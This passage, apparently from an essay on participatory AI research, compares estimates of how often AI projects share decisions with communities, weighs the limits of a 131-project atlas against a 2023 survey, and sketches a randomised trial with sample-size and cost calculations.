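A wrong guess about the number of duplicates would not change the share much. It would be 0.1 per cent if none of the records were duplicates and 0.4 per cent if three quarters were. Missing papers matter more. If the search found only one in ten relevant papers, the true share would be about 2 per cent, ten times as high but still very low.

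However, many of the 21 papers are not participatory. "Community" here means any setting outside an academic hospital, and a study could qualify by taking its data from such a setting. One analysed 158,714 Twitter posts by American public-insurance agencies and the organisations that manage care for them. Most of the others recruited people from the community as research subjects or used existing data about them.

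The only paper with community stakeholders describes software that searches children's medical records for signs of abuse. The stakeholders were county child-protection staff and paediatricians from outside the main hospital. Parents are not mentioned among them. In Allegheny County, professionals also spoke for the families.

Medicine as a whole may not do any better. Doughtery, Salib and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion of Community-Based Participatory Research in High-Impact Medical Journals*, checked 5,624 research articles from nine leading journals in four sample years and found that six (0.1 per cent) used CBPR. They counted only papers that described their approach as CBPR or something similar. This is a much stricter test than using data from outside a hospital, so the two percentages don't show that AI researchers involve communities more often. Five of the six papers named their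 community partners, three gave details of what the partners did, and none explained how the team had followed the principles of CBPR. A reviewer would struggle to tell from such papers whether projects that shared more power had better results.

### An atlas of 131 projects

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, lists 39 as community-led and only six as public consultations. In 85 projects, or 65 per cent, people took part in formulating the problem. By contrast, in the 2023 survey by Delgado and colleagues, only eight of 80 teams, or 10 per cent, involved stakeholders to shape a system's scope and purpose.

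The atlas and the 2023 survey have different results mainly because they used different inclusion criteria, not because the field was transformed in three years. The atlas includes a project only if public documents describe a way for affected people, community representatives or front-line workers to influence decisions, so it leaves out projects that only tested a system on users. The 2023 survey included any team that reported using participatory techniques to design an AI system, however little its participants could decide.

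The reported rate of shared problem formulation can depend heavily on which projects are counted. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects only ask people about the screen. The other 100 share some decisions, and 65 of those share problem formulation. A survey of all 1,000 would correctly report a rate of 6.5 per cent, while an atlas of only those 100 would correctly report 65 per cent.

The two collections also draw on different sources. Delgado and colleagues read academic papers about designing systems. The atlas includes 95 projects from an earlier review and others from research and practice, including public registers of algorithms and Indigenous language technology. Many of these would never appear at a computing conference, and some are mainly ways to oversee a system that already exists.

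The atlas and the 2023 survey agree more closely on the technical work. In the atlas, people took part in problem formulation in 85 projects, model training in 16 and model development in nine. A project can count at several stages. Even though the atlas chose projects for sharing influence, communities seldom had a documented part in building the model. In the 2023 survey, eight of 80 teams took input on the model.

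Mushkani says the atlas is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe. Projects with a website and a communications officer are also easier to find than those a village runs through a messaging group. The labels are judgements based on public documents, and 24 of the 131 projects are marked as doubtful and in need of further review. Even when a document shows that people had a way to influence a decision, it may not show whether they changed it.

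The atlas also doesn't show how long projects last. It has a start year for every project but an end year for only 29. It lists 79 as active, although a web page may stay online long after the work has stopped. The other labels are for completed, published, pilot, funded and legacy projects, with none for projects that failed or that their communities rejected.

### The missing evidence

Few machine-learning studies compare a participatory system with a non-participatory version. Collective Constitutional AI came close, but the researchers tested the models and not their effects on people's lives. The Pittsburgh team compared its algorithm only with human dispatchers.

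Community partners have written few of the accounts of these projects. Researchers usually decide what to ask them, which answers to quote and whether to publish. Partners who hope for another grant have good reason to avoid criticism, and those who left in anger may never be interviewed. Failures go unreported for similar reasons. Kim and colleagues learned of three abandoned tools only by interviewing the people who had built them.

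In *How is who*, Caniglia and Russo (2024) argue that rankings of evidence that put randomised trials first suit participatory research badly, because its results depend on local politics, culture and the people involved. They prefer to treat evidence as "clues for action", which support a decision without making it certain and which the people affected help to interpret. This fairly describes how a tenants' association would use research, but a funder choosing between a cheap workshop and an expensive partnership also needs to know whether the partnership gets more families into homes.

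### A study that would fill the gaps

A trial could use the software that finds missing documents in housing applications. Researchers would recruit housing offices in different towns, each together with a local tenants' association, and randomly assign the offices to two groups. In one group, the association would share every decision with the developers for three years, including whether to build anything. In the other, the developers would hold a single workshop and proceed as usual. Both groups should have the same total budget, or the trial would partly test the effect of extra money.

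The main outcome would be the share of eligible families whose applications fail. It has to cover every office, including any where tenants refuse the software, because dropping those offices would remove the cases in which the partnership had made the most difference.

Suppose that 20 per cent of eligible families fail under the usual approach and that a fall to 15 per cent would be worth having. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group would need this many applications if they were all independent:

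7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 902

Applications from the same office are not independent, because the families deal with the same staff and rules. If researchers check 200 applications per office, and 2 per cent of the variation in results lies between offices, they must multiply the required number of applications by 1 + 199 × 0.02, or 4.98. Each group then needs about 4,490 applications, which means 23 offices. At the earlier estimate of $189,240 each, the 23 partnerships would cost about $4.4 million, excluding software.

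This calculation also shows why a single project can't settle the question, however many people it serves. A study of one partnership and 10,000 tenants has a lot of data on tenants but a sample of only one partnership.

Researchers would measure the other outcomes during the study. They would test the software separately on groups such as recent immigrants and check a year after the handover whether staff still used it. To measure power, they could count from the minutes how many of the tenants' requests changed a decision, instead of asking people whether they felt influential. Each association would receive money to publish its own account, which the researchers could answer but not edit. Every project would go on a public list before it began, so that none could disappear without a report.

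The trial would have its own weaknesses. Everyone would know which group they were in, and offices willing to join might be unusually open to tenants' views. If the result were positive, researchers would still need the interviews and minutes to work out whether the veto, the regular meetings or the tenants' local knowledge had made the difference.

Teams can make a smaller comparison now. HEROIC's developers, for example, could train their model twice on the same records, once with the usable features that advocates and clinicians suggested and once without them, then test both versions on new patients. This would take little work, but it would measure only the effect on performance. If both versions did equally well, the suggestions might still affect how staff talk to patients. The team could examine that in its planned pilot by recording how many people start PrEP.
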